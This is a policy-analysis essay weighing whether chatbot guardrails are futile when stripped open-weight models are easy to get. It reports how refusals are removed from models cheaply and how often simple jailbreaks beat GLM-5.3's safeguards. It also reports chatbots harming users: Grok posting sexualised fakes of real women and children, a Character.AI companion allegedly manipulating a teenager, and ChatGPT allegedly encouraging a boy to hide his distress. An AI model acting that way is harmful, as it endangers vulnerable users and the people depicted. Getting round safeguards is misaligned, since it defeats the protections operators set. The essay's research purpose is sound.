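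The rest of the evidence could come from operators' own records. An auditor could take all the accounts refused help with fraud in a given month and count how many later got a usable answer on the same subject from the same chatbot, and how many the company closed first. Companies are unlikely to volunteer these figures, but a law could give outsiders access to the records. According to Ortutay, Amodei has called for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, and for evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access". If 80 of every 100 people in the trial got their answer within two hours, the first premise would be close enough to true. If only five did, and the auditors found similar results, an operator could not plausibly argue that its guardrails were futile because experts can defeat them.

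## How cheap, capable and available stripped models are

If hosted chatbots do turn most fraudsters away, the futility argument depends on its second premise, that a free model without content rules is easy to get. Such models are cheap and easy to find, but whether they are good enough depends on what the user wants and how much computing power he can get.

### The cost of removing guardrails

In 2023, removing a model's refusals took a little money and some expertise. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) removed them from a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights, and models are usually sized by how many they have. The researchers knew how to train a model, which most fraudsters do not.

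By 2026, stripping a model's safeguards took hardly any expertise. That May, the Financial Times published an investigation with Alice, an AI security company. According to a summary by the law firm Akerman, a journalist used a free program to strip Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes on a standard laptop. The altered model then answered questions about biological agents and malicious software that the original had refused. The program's author said he had stripped Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

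Calling the machine "standard" may understate what is needed, because the main version of Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters, too many for a cheap computer. WYSU reports that Alice's chief executive told NPR a laptop costing about $400 was enough, which is believable for small models. Both accounts depend partly on Alice, which sells safety testing for AI models.

Larger models cost more to strip. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that a Palo Alto start-up sells in altered form. But once one person pays to strip a model and publishes the result, anyone else can download it.

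### What the counts mean

In May 2026 Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models that had been stripped in one particular way, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to WYSU. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 6,500 for July but covers a wider set of labels, so the two counts can't show how fast the number grew that summer. The developer of the free program used to alter models credits it with over 3,500 altered models and 13 million downloads.

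These totals probably overstate how many distinct models there are and how many people download them. Many of the entries are presumably the same few models in different sizes and file formats. One person may download several, and automated systems download the same file repeatedly. Thirteen million downloads is also only about what OpenAI's unaltered gpt-oss-120b gets in four months. Still, if only one download in a hundred came from a new person, 130,000 people would have a copy.

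Hugging Face removes some stripped models. Its policy forbids models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but someone can strip a model without designing it for either purpose. In early October the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader labelled as meant for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another stripped GLM-5.3, which users could download after accepting some conditions, and that models advertised for hacking by other uploaders remained on the site. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed only that model.

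People can pay to use stripped models without downloading them. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) describes a subscription service, launched in September, that runs the models for its customers.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Removing refusals makes a model comply with more requests but adds no knowledge or skill, so a stripped model is roughly as capable as the open-weight model it came from. Several groups have estimated how many months open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, and its *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, adds results on particular skills. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the gap in cyberattack skills. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* in 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on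 the forum LessWrong, compares scores on 17 tests, eight of which have secret questions.

| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General capability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cyberattack skills of GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
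| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattack skills of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with secret questions | 8 to 10 months |

The last two rows suggest that the shorter estimates understate the gap. Developers can tune a model to test questions they have seen, or to similar ones, but not to secret questions. Models can also improve a lot in four months. Epoch AI equates the average gap in its index with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

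It isn't clear whether open models are catching up with closed ones. AISI found that open models released between January and September 2025 trailed by six to ten months in cyberattack skills, so GLM-5.2 had narrowed that gap somewhat. But Epoch AI's estimates suggest that the gap in general capability widened slightly.

For the man's fraud the gap hardly matters, since the original LLaMA could already write a note like his.

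The gap matters much more for cyberattacks, because defenders can use the months before a new skill spreads to repair their software. Anthropic tried to give them that time in April 2026 by restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete attacks by itself. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that an open-weight model could do much the same. According to Vonk's summary, GLM-5.3 built a working attack on a known flaw in the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, so an attacker might not need a stripped version at all.

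Anthropic competes with the Chinese company behind GLM-5.3 and has an interest in making open models look dangerous. But Epoch AI, which does not sell models, found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

So far the damage seems limited. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. This is mildly reassuring, but investigators can take months to trace an attack and may never learn which model the attacker used.

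### What runs at home

Most of the models in the table are far too large for a laptop. SecureWorld's *Alert* lists GLM-5.2 at 744 billion parameters. If each takes one byte of memory, the model needs 744 gigabytes. Storing the parameters less precisely can halve that to 372, with some loss of accuracy. The gaming card in Epoch AI's estimate for home computers has 32 gigabytes. The largest models on Epoch AI's list have about 33 billion parameters, which take around 17 gigabytes at half a byte each. A hobbyist can run a larger model from a computer's ordinary memory, but it answers very slowly.

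Anyone who wants to run GLM-5.2 at a useful speed will therefore usually rent a server. Eight data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes each would comfortably hold the compressed version. At the roughly $4 per processor-hour that Alpaca's developers paid in 2023, the server would cost around $32 an hour. A gang planning to extort money from a hospital can easily afford this, but the inference provider would have a record of its payments and could close its account. Only groups that can buy their own hardware, such as a foreign intelligence service, can avoid relying on a provider.

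Models that can run on home computers are weaker, though how much weaker depends on the task. Epoch AI based its estimate of a six-to-twelve-month lag on standard tests, and warns that the lag in real use may be longer because developers are more likely to tune small models to those tests. On one set of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which can run on a good laptop, scored 62%, while GPT-5, released at almost the same time, scored 85%.

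The gap is smaller for ordinary writing. Epoch AI also lists scores from LMArena, a site where people see answers from two unnamed models and pick the one they like better. The best home-sized model on the list, a July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3, scored 1,382, and GPT-5 scored 1,461. Under the standard rating formula, people would prefer the home model's answer about 39% of the time. All these figures are from August 2025, and both kinds of model have improved since. They suggest that a home model would be only slightly worse for writing the man's message, but a good deal worse for answering a hard chemistry question.

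### Damage from stripping

Removing guardrails can also make a model worse at other things, so Akerman's claim that a stripped model retains its full capabilities is too strong.

*BadLlama* found that the altered Llama 2 kept its general abilities. Andrew Arditi and colleagues, whose 2024 research underlies many current tools, found that most of their altered models scored about as well as the originals on tests of knowledge and reasoning, though scores on a test of truthfulness fell. In 2025 Richard Young compared several removal tools on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Changes in scores on school mathematics problems ranged from a gain of 1.5 percentage points to a loss of almost 19, depending on the tool and the model.

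A careful modifier can probably keep the damage small, but a person who downloads one of 6,000 models has little idea how careful its modifier was. Many modifiers also leave some refusals in place. The uploader of the stripped GLM-5.3 that stayed on Hugging Face says it still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests, and one of the two stripped models in the terrorism pilot declined about a tenth. These flaws matter little to a fraudster, who can read the message and see whether it is convincing. They matter more to someone following instructions for a weapon, because a single wrong quantity can ruin the result and he may be unable to spot it.

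### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers cannot reliably stop people from removing a model's refusals, but they may be able to make the removal less useful. Most of a model's knowledge comes from the large body of text used at the start of its training. If the developer takes out the documents about, say, making pathogens more dangerous, someone can still strip the finished model of its refusals, but it will contain little information on that subject.

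The main test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. A quick check cleared most documents, and a more careful one examined the rest. The filtered models did much worse than the others on questions about dangerous biology and about as well on unrelated subjects.

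The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats, enough to fill about 2,000 long books. Earlier researchers' safeguards, added after initial training, failed at least ten times sooner. Anyone who could collect and sort that much material would probably not need a small language model to explain it.

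Casper and colleagues estimate that the filter used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, though it also threw out many harmless documents. Removing material that would help a terrorist might also make the model less helpful to a biologist working on vaccines.

The filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it in the request. Someone who already has a dangerous paper, or who connects the model to a search engine that can find one, may therefore still get help understanding it.

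It is also uncertain whether the result extends to the models that matter most, such as GLM-5.2, which is more than 100 times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models need much more thorough filtering, because they can learn more from fewer examples. They also cite an ineffective attempt at filtering for gpt-oss, which may have failed because of how the developers carried it out. Such a mistake is expensive because a developer may notice it only at the end of a long training run and then have to start again.

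Another approach is to train a finished model to resist later tampering, but the results have been fragile. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested such defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the attack, even to its random settings, could defeat a safeguard that had seemed to hold. Casper and colleagues think the realistic aim is to make tampering too laborious for most people.

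### Which harms filtering could reduce

Filtering works best on specialised knowledge that is easy to separate from everything else. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing a whole field of science can have a lasting effect, while filtering out toxic language or very narrow scientific topics does not. Biological weapons are therefore the most promising case for filtering. Hacking knowledge is much harder to filter, because most of what helps someone attack a hospital's network also helps its staff defend it.

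Filtering training data in a similar way would not stop the man. His message requires only a sense of how frightened sons write to their mothers, and a developer would have to discard letters, novels and most family conversation to keep a model from learning that. Filtering would not stop the companion chatbot that kept the girl talking either, because it relied on affection, flattery and an interest in her day, all of which a useful chatbot needs to some degree. A developer can train a companion to point her towards help, but someone who modifies the model can reverse that training.

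The second premise is therefore close to true for fraud and manipulative conversation, and has been for some time. It is doubtful for biological weapons, where small errors matter and developers have at least one promising defence. Cyberattacks fall in between, because the best open models are now dangerous but most attackers would have to rent the computing power to run them.

Researchers could get better evidence by giving ordinary people a laptop, an internet connection and an afternoon, and counting how many ended up with a working stripped model. Those who succeeded would then attempt a safe task that resembled the harmful one, such as growing a harmless microbe or breaking into a computer built for the test. Other volunteers would attempt the same task with only a search engine, or with a leading hosted chatbot whose operator had switched off its guardrails. Testing the same open model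 before and after stripping would show how much of any shortfall came from the stripping.

If the people using stripped models did as well as those using the unrestricted hosted chatbot, the premise would hold for that task. If they did no better than the people using a search engine, ChatGPT's refusal would still deny a would-be attacker help he couldn't easily get elsewhere.

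## Whether people who are refused move to open models

The third premise of the futility argument is that people whom a hosted chatbot refuses will look for a model stripped of its safeguards of their own accord, whereas volunteers in a trial look for one because a researcher asks them to. Most of the dispute depends on whether this premise is true, because safeguards that sometimes fail still stop some people, and a good substitute does no damage if those people never look for it.

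### A formula for the harm prevented

A simple formula combines the three premises:

share of harm prevented = h × b × (1 − d × s)

Here h is the share of harm that passes through hosted chatbots, and b is the share of that harm that an operator's precautions block. Among blocked users, d is the share who switch to a substitute, and s is the share of switchers who succeed there, so d × s is the share who get what they wanted anyway. In the earlier example of 100 fraudsters, h was 1, b was 0.8, d was 0.75 and s was 1, which gives 0.2, or 20 frauds prevented.

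The two cases below are illustrations with invented figures.

| | Distressed teenager | Determined attacker |
|---|---|---|
| h: harm that passes through hosted chatbots | 0.98 | 0.7 |
| b: share that precautions block | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| d: blocked users who switch | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| s: switchers who succeed | 1 | 0.9 |
| Harm prevented | about 47% | about 12% |

The teenager, like the girl with the companion chatbot, is unlikely to go looking for another model if the chatbot interrupts the conversation to suggest a hotline. The attacker has a goal and keeps trying. The precautions block 42% of the attacker's harm (0.7 × 0.6), close to the teenager's 49%, but they prevent only a quarter as much, mainly because d differs between the two cases.

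Even if half the blocked teenagers switched to open models, the duty would still prevent about 25% of the harm in that group. Halving the share of blocked attackers who switch would raise the harm prevented in their group from 12% to 27%.

An average d can mislead. Suppose a chatbot blocks 90 casual users, of whom 5% switch, and ten determined ones, of whom 80% switch. About 12 or 13 of the 100 switch, but if each determined user would do 20 times as much harm as a casual one, the switchers account for 57% of the harm. The formula's d should therefore measure harm rather than people. The formula also treats the amount of attempted harm as fixed, which leaves out people who would never have tried if a popular chatbot hadn't made it easy.

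### Where teenagers talk to chatbots

For teenagers, h is probably close to 1. *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), by Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, found that 81% of children who use the internet had used a chatbot in the previous six months. The survey covered 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September, according to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026). Among the children who had used a chatbot, 53% had used one for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to, so about 7% of children online talk to a chatbot for company. In Australia, eSafety's *Talking to machines* similarly found that 8% of children aged 10 to 17 had used an AI companion.

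The chatbots teenagers report using are hosted services. In a Pew Research Center survey of American teenagers, 59% had used ChatGPT, 23% Gemini, 20% Meta AI and 9% Character.AI, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*.

These surveys measure use rather than harm. A boy might ask ChatGPT about algebra every day and confide in a small companion site once a week. But the small site also runs on an operator's servers, so it counts towards h, even if a regulator would have more trouble finding its owner.

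### What attackers and criminals use

Evidence about attackers is much thinner. Tech Against Terrorism tracks real plots and attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. By July 2026 it had listed more than 30, involving at least 11 tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. Some attackers might have managed without AI, so this total does not measure how many deaths the tools caused.

The totals don't separate hosted chatbots from downloaded models, so they can't be used to estimate h. Even a full breakdown would probably overstate h, because a company can give the police a record of a suspect's conversations, while a model on a laptop may leave no record. The number of tools is more informative about d. An attacker refused by one chatbot can try another hosted chatbot before he considers an open model. A duty that covered only the two or three largest operators would leave him several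 easy alternatives.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest study of open models in crime. It identified 11,598 "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, about three-quarters of which were compressed copies of other models. "Uncensored" is a wider category than stripped models because it includes models that were never trained to refuse. The study also found 52 websites built on uncensored models, of which 37 offered erotic role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. Only 32 of the 16,106 listings it collected from three crime forums concerned uncensored models.

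This is weak evidence that criminals had not moved to open models in large numbers. The search relied on the names of known models, so it would have missed a fraudster who used one without naming it. There is also no count of listings about hosted chatbots for comparison. The study is from 2025, before open models became much better at hacking.

Of the 52 websites, 71% also offered closed models or ordinary models with safeguards in place. One role-play service with about 14,000 active users reserved more powerful models, including GPT-4, for its more expensive subscriptions. Some of its customers apparently thought a better model was worth paying for, even though they already had a chatbot that wouldn't refuse them.

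People who use these websites have switched from one operator to another, and the same law can apply to both operators if they are in the same country. If the duty in the attacker example also covered the websites, switchers would have to run a model themselves. If that lowered s from 0.9 to 0.5, the share of harm prevented would rise from 12% to about 25%.

### Grok in January 2026

The closest thing to a test of the whole argument came from Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Anyone on the social network X can ask Grok's account to alter a photograph, and it posts the result publicly. People had been able to make sexualised fakes of real women with open models for years, so if availability were all that mattered, one more source should have made little difference.

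*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December 2025, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and more than 4.4 million in the next nine days. The journalists conservatively estimate that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that also counted images of men and children, put the total number of sexualised images at just over three million, including more than 23,000 of children. For comparison, MrDeepFakes, one of the largest forums for such fakes, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

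Some Grok users may have stopped making fakes elsewhere, but no known site was producing nearly enough of them for that to explain the increase. Without Grok, most of the images would presumably never have been made.

On 8 January X limited image creation to paying users, and the number of images fell markedly. The following week it said nobody could use Grok's account on X to make images of real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that about half the images in a sample from late December showed people in minimal clothing. By 13–14 January the share was below 10%. A craze like this would have faded somewhat anyway, but probably not so quickly.

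The restrictions did not stop everyone. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) examined about 50,000 conversations between 19 February and 27 March in which Grok had produced an image. In about 3% of them, it had made a sexualised image of a real person, and the user's wording nearly always implied that this person was someone other than the user. Of the 839 users who requested these images, 170 did so repeatedly and accounted for 56% of the cases. Nine users accounted for 20%. Banning those nine would remove their cases from X, but such persistent users are also the most likely to continue elsewhere.

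It is much less clear where the others went. They didn't need an open model, because Grok's app and website remained available and produced more explicit images than its account on X. Some probably moved to the app or website, some may have found other services, and some presumably lost interest.

One public forum can have taken only a tiny fraction of the people who left Grok. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026, *From Celebrities to Anyone*) studied a 4chan board where people ask others to make sexual fakes, and found 24,105 images and videos posted between 27 January and 8 March, or about 590 a day. At its peak, Grok produced around 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. Even if everything on the board came from people who had left Grok, it would be only 0.3% of that volume. The comparison is rough, because the board's images were sexually explicit and many of Grok's were not.

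The episode is good evidence about casual abuse. Grok required no skill or money, and it could post the picture under the woman's photograph, where she and her followers would see it. A model running on a laptop doesn't provide that audience. The man with the fake message doesn't want one, and he expects to make money, so he has more reason than most Grok users to look for a substitute.

### People who can't do it themselves

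The same 4chan board gives some idea of s among people who want something badly but lack the skill to make it. Cui and colleagues counted 16,876 requests and matched only 22.6% of them to a result. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the matching relied on recognising faces. Open models dominated what people did make. One family of them produced 42% of the wholly synthetic images, and a single open model produced two-thirds of the videos. Among committed abusers, h may therefore be well below one half, so a duty on operators of hosted services can do little about them. But most of the people making requests seem to have been unable or unwilling to run those open models, and they depended on a few who could. A fifth of the material came from 61 regular contributors.

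Less skilled users can have a commercial website produce the images for them. *It Takes a Forum* (Bernardo B. P. and Kevin R. B., 2026) found that the more technical users gathered on 4chan and exchanged files for adapting open models. On Reddit, where users tended to be less skilled, it found links to 54 of these commercial websites.

The 23% rate is far below the 0.9 in the attacker example, but it applies to people who rely on a stranger to help them for free. Someone who pays a website will succeed more often. Someone who wants only text will too, because a small language model is easier to run at home than a video model.

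### Pornography sites after age checks

Researchers have measured displacement more directly for pornography. Since 2023, 25 American states have passed laws requiring adult websites to verify their visitors' ages. Pornhub and some other large sites responded by blocking everyone in those states, while others ignored the law. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) followed the browsing of individual people before and after, and worked out what happened to every 100 hours they had spent on the leading adult sites:

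- About 50 hours had been on sites that never restricted access.
- About 30 continued on restricted sites through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location.
- About 10 moved from restricted sites to sites that ignored the law.
- About 10 disappeared.

These figures fit the formula. Half the hours were on sites that obeyed the law, so h is 0.5. VPNs defeated the block for 30 of those 50 hours, which leaves 20 and makes b 0.4. Half of the 20 moved elsewhere, so d × s is 0.5. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.4 and by 0.5 gives the 10% that disappeared. Displacement accounts for little of why the reduction was so small. Without it, the reduction would still have been only 20%, because 50 hours were on sites that didn't obey the law and VPNs defeated the block for another 30.

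*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, an earlier study, used internet searches. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main site that complied had fallen by 51%, while searches for a large site that didn't comply had risen by 48.1% and searches for VPNs by 23.6%. The two sites started from different levels, so the similar percentages don't mean that total searches stayed the same, and the researchers think total consumption probably fell. Searches are a weaker measure than hours, because a regular visitor may type the address directly.

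The comparison with chatbots is imperfect. Another pornography site is free, a click away and much like the first, so switching is far easier than setting up a model at home. A website that offers a model stripped of its safeguards is almost as convenient, although it may charge. The blocked sites also turned away every visitor in a state, whereas ChatGPT refuses only particular requests. A user who is refused one answer loses less than someone shut out of a whole site and may be more willing to give up.

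The greatest difference is in what people wanted. Visitors to Pornhub wanted what the law restricted, so they are a fair comparison for adults who want erotic role-play, and perhaps for the man. They are a poor comparison for the girl, who wanted somebody to talk to and wasn't looking for a chatbot that didn't mention a hotline.

British children's responses to age checks offer some evidence of whether people who are refused by a chatbot will move to open models. In May 2026 Ofcom found that 51% of children aged 8 to 17 who used popular online services had been asked to prove their age. Only 5% of children said they had got round an age check, though 16% thought they could, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms*. If both figures cover the same children, about one in ten of those who met a check got past it. Children may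 not admit to this in a survey, but the gap between 16% and 5% suggests that many who think they can avoid a restriction don't.

### The closure of a deepfake forum

Committed users behave differently. In May 2025, the deepfake pornography site MrDeepFakes shut down after a service provider withdrew. A week earlier, the House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people, including fakes, without their consent. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used other kinds of pornography on three other forums to estimate what would have happened to the fakes there without these two events.

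Activity rose on all three forums. One gained about 737 posts a week beyond the estimate, along with 111 newly active contributors. A second gained about 100 posts a week in its AI category. The 4chan request board gained roughly 3,300, but this result is less certain because the whole site had been offline for most of the two weeks before the vote.

Displacement can't fully explain the increase. Over its seven years, MrDeepFakes received about 48,700 posts, or roughly 134 a week. The first forum's increase alone was more than five times that weekly rate, and it began in March, before the closure. Interest in making fakes was evidently growing quickly for other reasons, such as better tools. Closing MrDeepFakes did not stop that growth and may have caused little of it.

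The people who posted on these forums had already chosen to make or request fakes, and they lost a meeting place rather than a tool. Their response therefore somewhat supports a high d among determined offenders. It is weak evidence about the millions of images from Grok, which were mostly requested by people who could get them with one short message.

### Replika and Character.AI in 2023

Some users have left hosted chatbots for open models because of content rules. Character.AI blocked sexual role-play, and in early 2023 volunteers trained an open model for people who disliked the filter. That February, Replika's maker removed erotic role-play from the companion app, which upset many users who regarded their companion as a partner. People on fan forums described moving to open models and helped one another set them up.

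Demand for erotic role-play has continued. Lin and colleagues found that 3,446 of the uncensored models they studied advertised it, compared with 413 that advertised hacking skills. Some people who modified models trained them on data that included text copied from Character.AI.

But people who leave are more visible on a forum than people who stay or give up. The posts show that d was above zero, but not whether it was 2% or 40%. In March 2023 Replika restored the feature for people who had joined before February, which suggests that many of them wanted their old companion back more than a new one. Attached users are also reluctant to leave because the company keeps their companion's memories, so they would have to start again with an open model.

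These cases are a good guide to what adults do when they lose a feature they enjoy, but not to what users would do if operators had a duty to respond to a crisis. Replika's users noticed at once what the company had taken away, while a teenager whose companion starts mentioning a hotline loses much less.

### The records that could measure displacement

Nobody has yet followed a large group of refused users to see what they did next. Several companies hold parts of the answer.

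Operators know whom they refused and whether those users rephrased the request, gave up or closed their accounts, but they can't see what a user does on another company's website. Model repositories record when people download models stripped of their safeguards, and inference providers know when customers start running one. If OpenAI tightened its rules on a Tuesday and downloads of stripped models doubled by Friday, that would be fair evidence of switching, especially if downloads of ordinary models stayed level. A law could require repositories and inference providers to give researchers daily totals without users' names.

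Companies that pay volunteers to have their browsing recorded could link refusals to later use of open models, much as Brown and colleagues did for pornography. Suppose a panel has 20,000 members, and hosted chatbots refuse a harmful request from 2% of them in a year, which gives 400 people to follow. If 5% switched, the researchers could estimate d to within about two percentage points. The volunteers would have to agree to share some of their conversations, which few criminals would do, so the result would be much more reliable for teenagers and casual users than for fraudsters.

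An operator could run a stronger test by introducing a new precaution in some regions several months before others. Researchers would then compare how much people in the two groups of regions use open models stripped of their safeguards and, ideally, how much harm occurs, such as reported fraud. They would have to choose a precaution that the operator could not responsibly introduce everywhere at once, because withholding, for example, a working crisis filter from half the country's children would be hard to justify.

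The police have the best records on serious crime. They can search a suspect's computer and ask chatbot companies for his conversations, so they can often learn whether a hosted chatbot refused him and what he used instead. Digital examiners could record this in every case that involves AI, even when they find no sign of an open model. A few hundred such records would give a better estimate of h and d for the man's kind of fraud than any forum could.

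## How courts divide responsibility between operators and users

A civil court has to decide what a particular user would have done if the chatbot had refused, while surveys can only estimate this across thousands of people. It also has to decide how much of the blame belongs to that user. Grieving families and state governments have begun to bring these questions to American courts. So far, these cases have produced many allegations and a few early rulings, but hardly any findings about what caused a death.

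### What a claimant has to prove

In a negligence case, the claimant must show that the company owed a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused the harm. To prove causation, the claimant must show that the harm probably would not have happened if the company had taken care, and that it was the kind of harm whose risk made the company's conduct careless.

A design defect claim concerns the product, not the company's behaviour. Some American courts treat a product as defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Others require the claimant to identify a safer design whose benefits would have outweighed its drawbacks. The family of the girl with the companion chatbot could propose a crisis filter as the safer design, and the operator could reply that it would raise too many false alarms.

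Misuse does not automatically defeat either claim, because companies must allow for misuse they can foresee. A chair maker, for example, should expect someone to stand on a chair to change a light bulb, but not to use it to hold up a car. Operators will find it hard to argue that they couldn't foresee users evading guardrails, because OpenAI publishes figures on how often bypass attempts succeed.

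A deliberate act by someone else can still break the chain of causation. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as such an act, with exceptions for defendants such as hospitals that had the person in their care. A stranger's crime often breaks the chain too, unless the defendant should have guarded against that crime. For example, a security firm that leaves a warehouse unlocked can be held liable for a burglary there.

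Courts can also split the blame. If a jury values a loss at $1 million and puts 40% of the fault on the user, the company pays $600,000. If the user's share is 60%, a company in California pays $400,000, but one in Florida will usually pay nothing, because Florida bars most claimants who are more than half at fault from recovering damages.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, then discovered his relationship with a Character.AI chatbot, and in October she sued the chatbot's maker and Google, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. She alleged that the app was designed to manipulate users and that it posed as a real person, even a lover.

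In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. She held that the companies had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the chatbot and could control that risk. A judge at that stage assumes the claimant's allegations are true and decides only whether they would add up to a legal claim, so Conway did not find that the chatbot caused the boy's death.

She also ruled that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her reasoning that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". On this view, the boy's conversations with the chatbot resulted from the app's design, so the company cannot easily present them as a separate cause of the harm.

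The Eric Goldman blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* calls the distinction between app and ideas nonsensical, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app says. That criticism is fair when the alleged defect is a missing crisis filter, since such a filter works by reading the conversation. It is less convincing for age checks and time limits, which work the same way whatever the chatbot says. Goldman adds that the First Amendment prevents the government from requiring age checks online, so an app cannot be defective for lacking one. However, a month after Conway's ruling, the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check ages, which weakens this objection at least for sexual role-play.

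The part of the ruling about Google may matter most to developers of open models. Conway let Garcia argue that Google was liable as a component maker because it had allegedly built the underlying model and helped integrate it into the app. Goldman fears that any company supplying a model could then be strictly liable for every product built on it. The allegation about integration suggests a narrower reading, since a developer that only publishes weights doesn't help build the app.

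Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that Character.AI has since cut its costs by adapting open-weight models instead of developing its own. Someone harmed by its chatbot in 2026 may have been talking to a model whose developer had no dealings with the company.

Conway also allowed a claim that Google had knowingly assisted Character.AI, partly because Google provided cloud computing tailored to the company's needs. She contrasted this with Twitter's ordinary service, which terrorists had used along with everyone else. An inference provider that rents processors to any customer looks more like Twitter, but it would look more like Google if it set up a special service for a seller of stripped models.

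No higher court reviewed Conway's ruling. As FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains, a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. In January 2026 Character.AI agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, so no jury decided whether the company had caused the boy's death. Other judges may find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

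### A bankrupt operator

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with between $50 million and $100 million in assets, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). The company listed potential litigation costs among its reasons, but they were probably not the main one. Computing cost about $7 million a month in 2026, and monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million, according to the chief executive's court declaration, as reported by Bot Mutiny.

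Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against the company. Claimants instead seek a share of whatever is left after secured lenders and the costs of the case are paid. If $30 million remained to meet $150 million in claims of equal rank, a family owed $5 million would get $1 million. A family that had settled but not yet been paid could be in the same position.

The proposed sale would also limit whom claimants can pursue. Character.ai announced on 2 December that a buyer called Smirks and Pangs had won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, and that Disney would pay $20 million for a licence and certain other assets (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The company wants to sell its assets free of all claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m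 sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the November contract, signed before the auction raised the price, required a court finding that the buyer had no liability for earlier conversations.

If the court approves such terms, someone harmed before the sale could claim against the sale money but probably not against the new owner, even if the same chatbot is still running. Claims against Google would then matter more to affected families, because bankruptcy generally protects only the company that files for it. The hearing is due on 7 and 8 December. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general have moved to block the sale over children's private data, not compensation.

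### Raine v. OpenAI

OpenAI has made the argument that went untested when Character.AI settled. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to hide his distress from his family and helped him plan his death. They also say that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages about self-harm but did not end the conversations.

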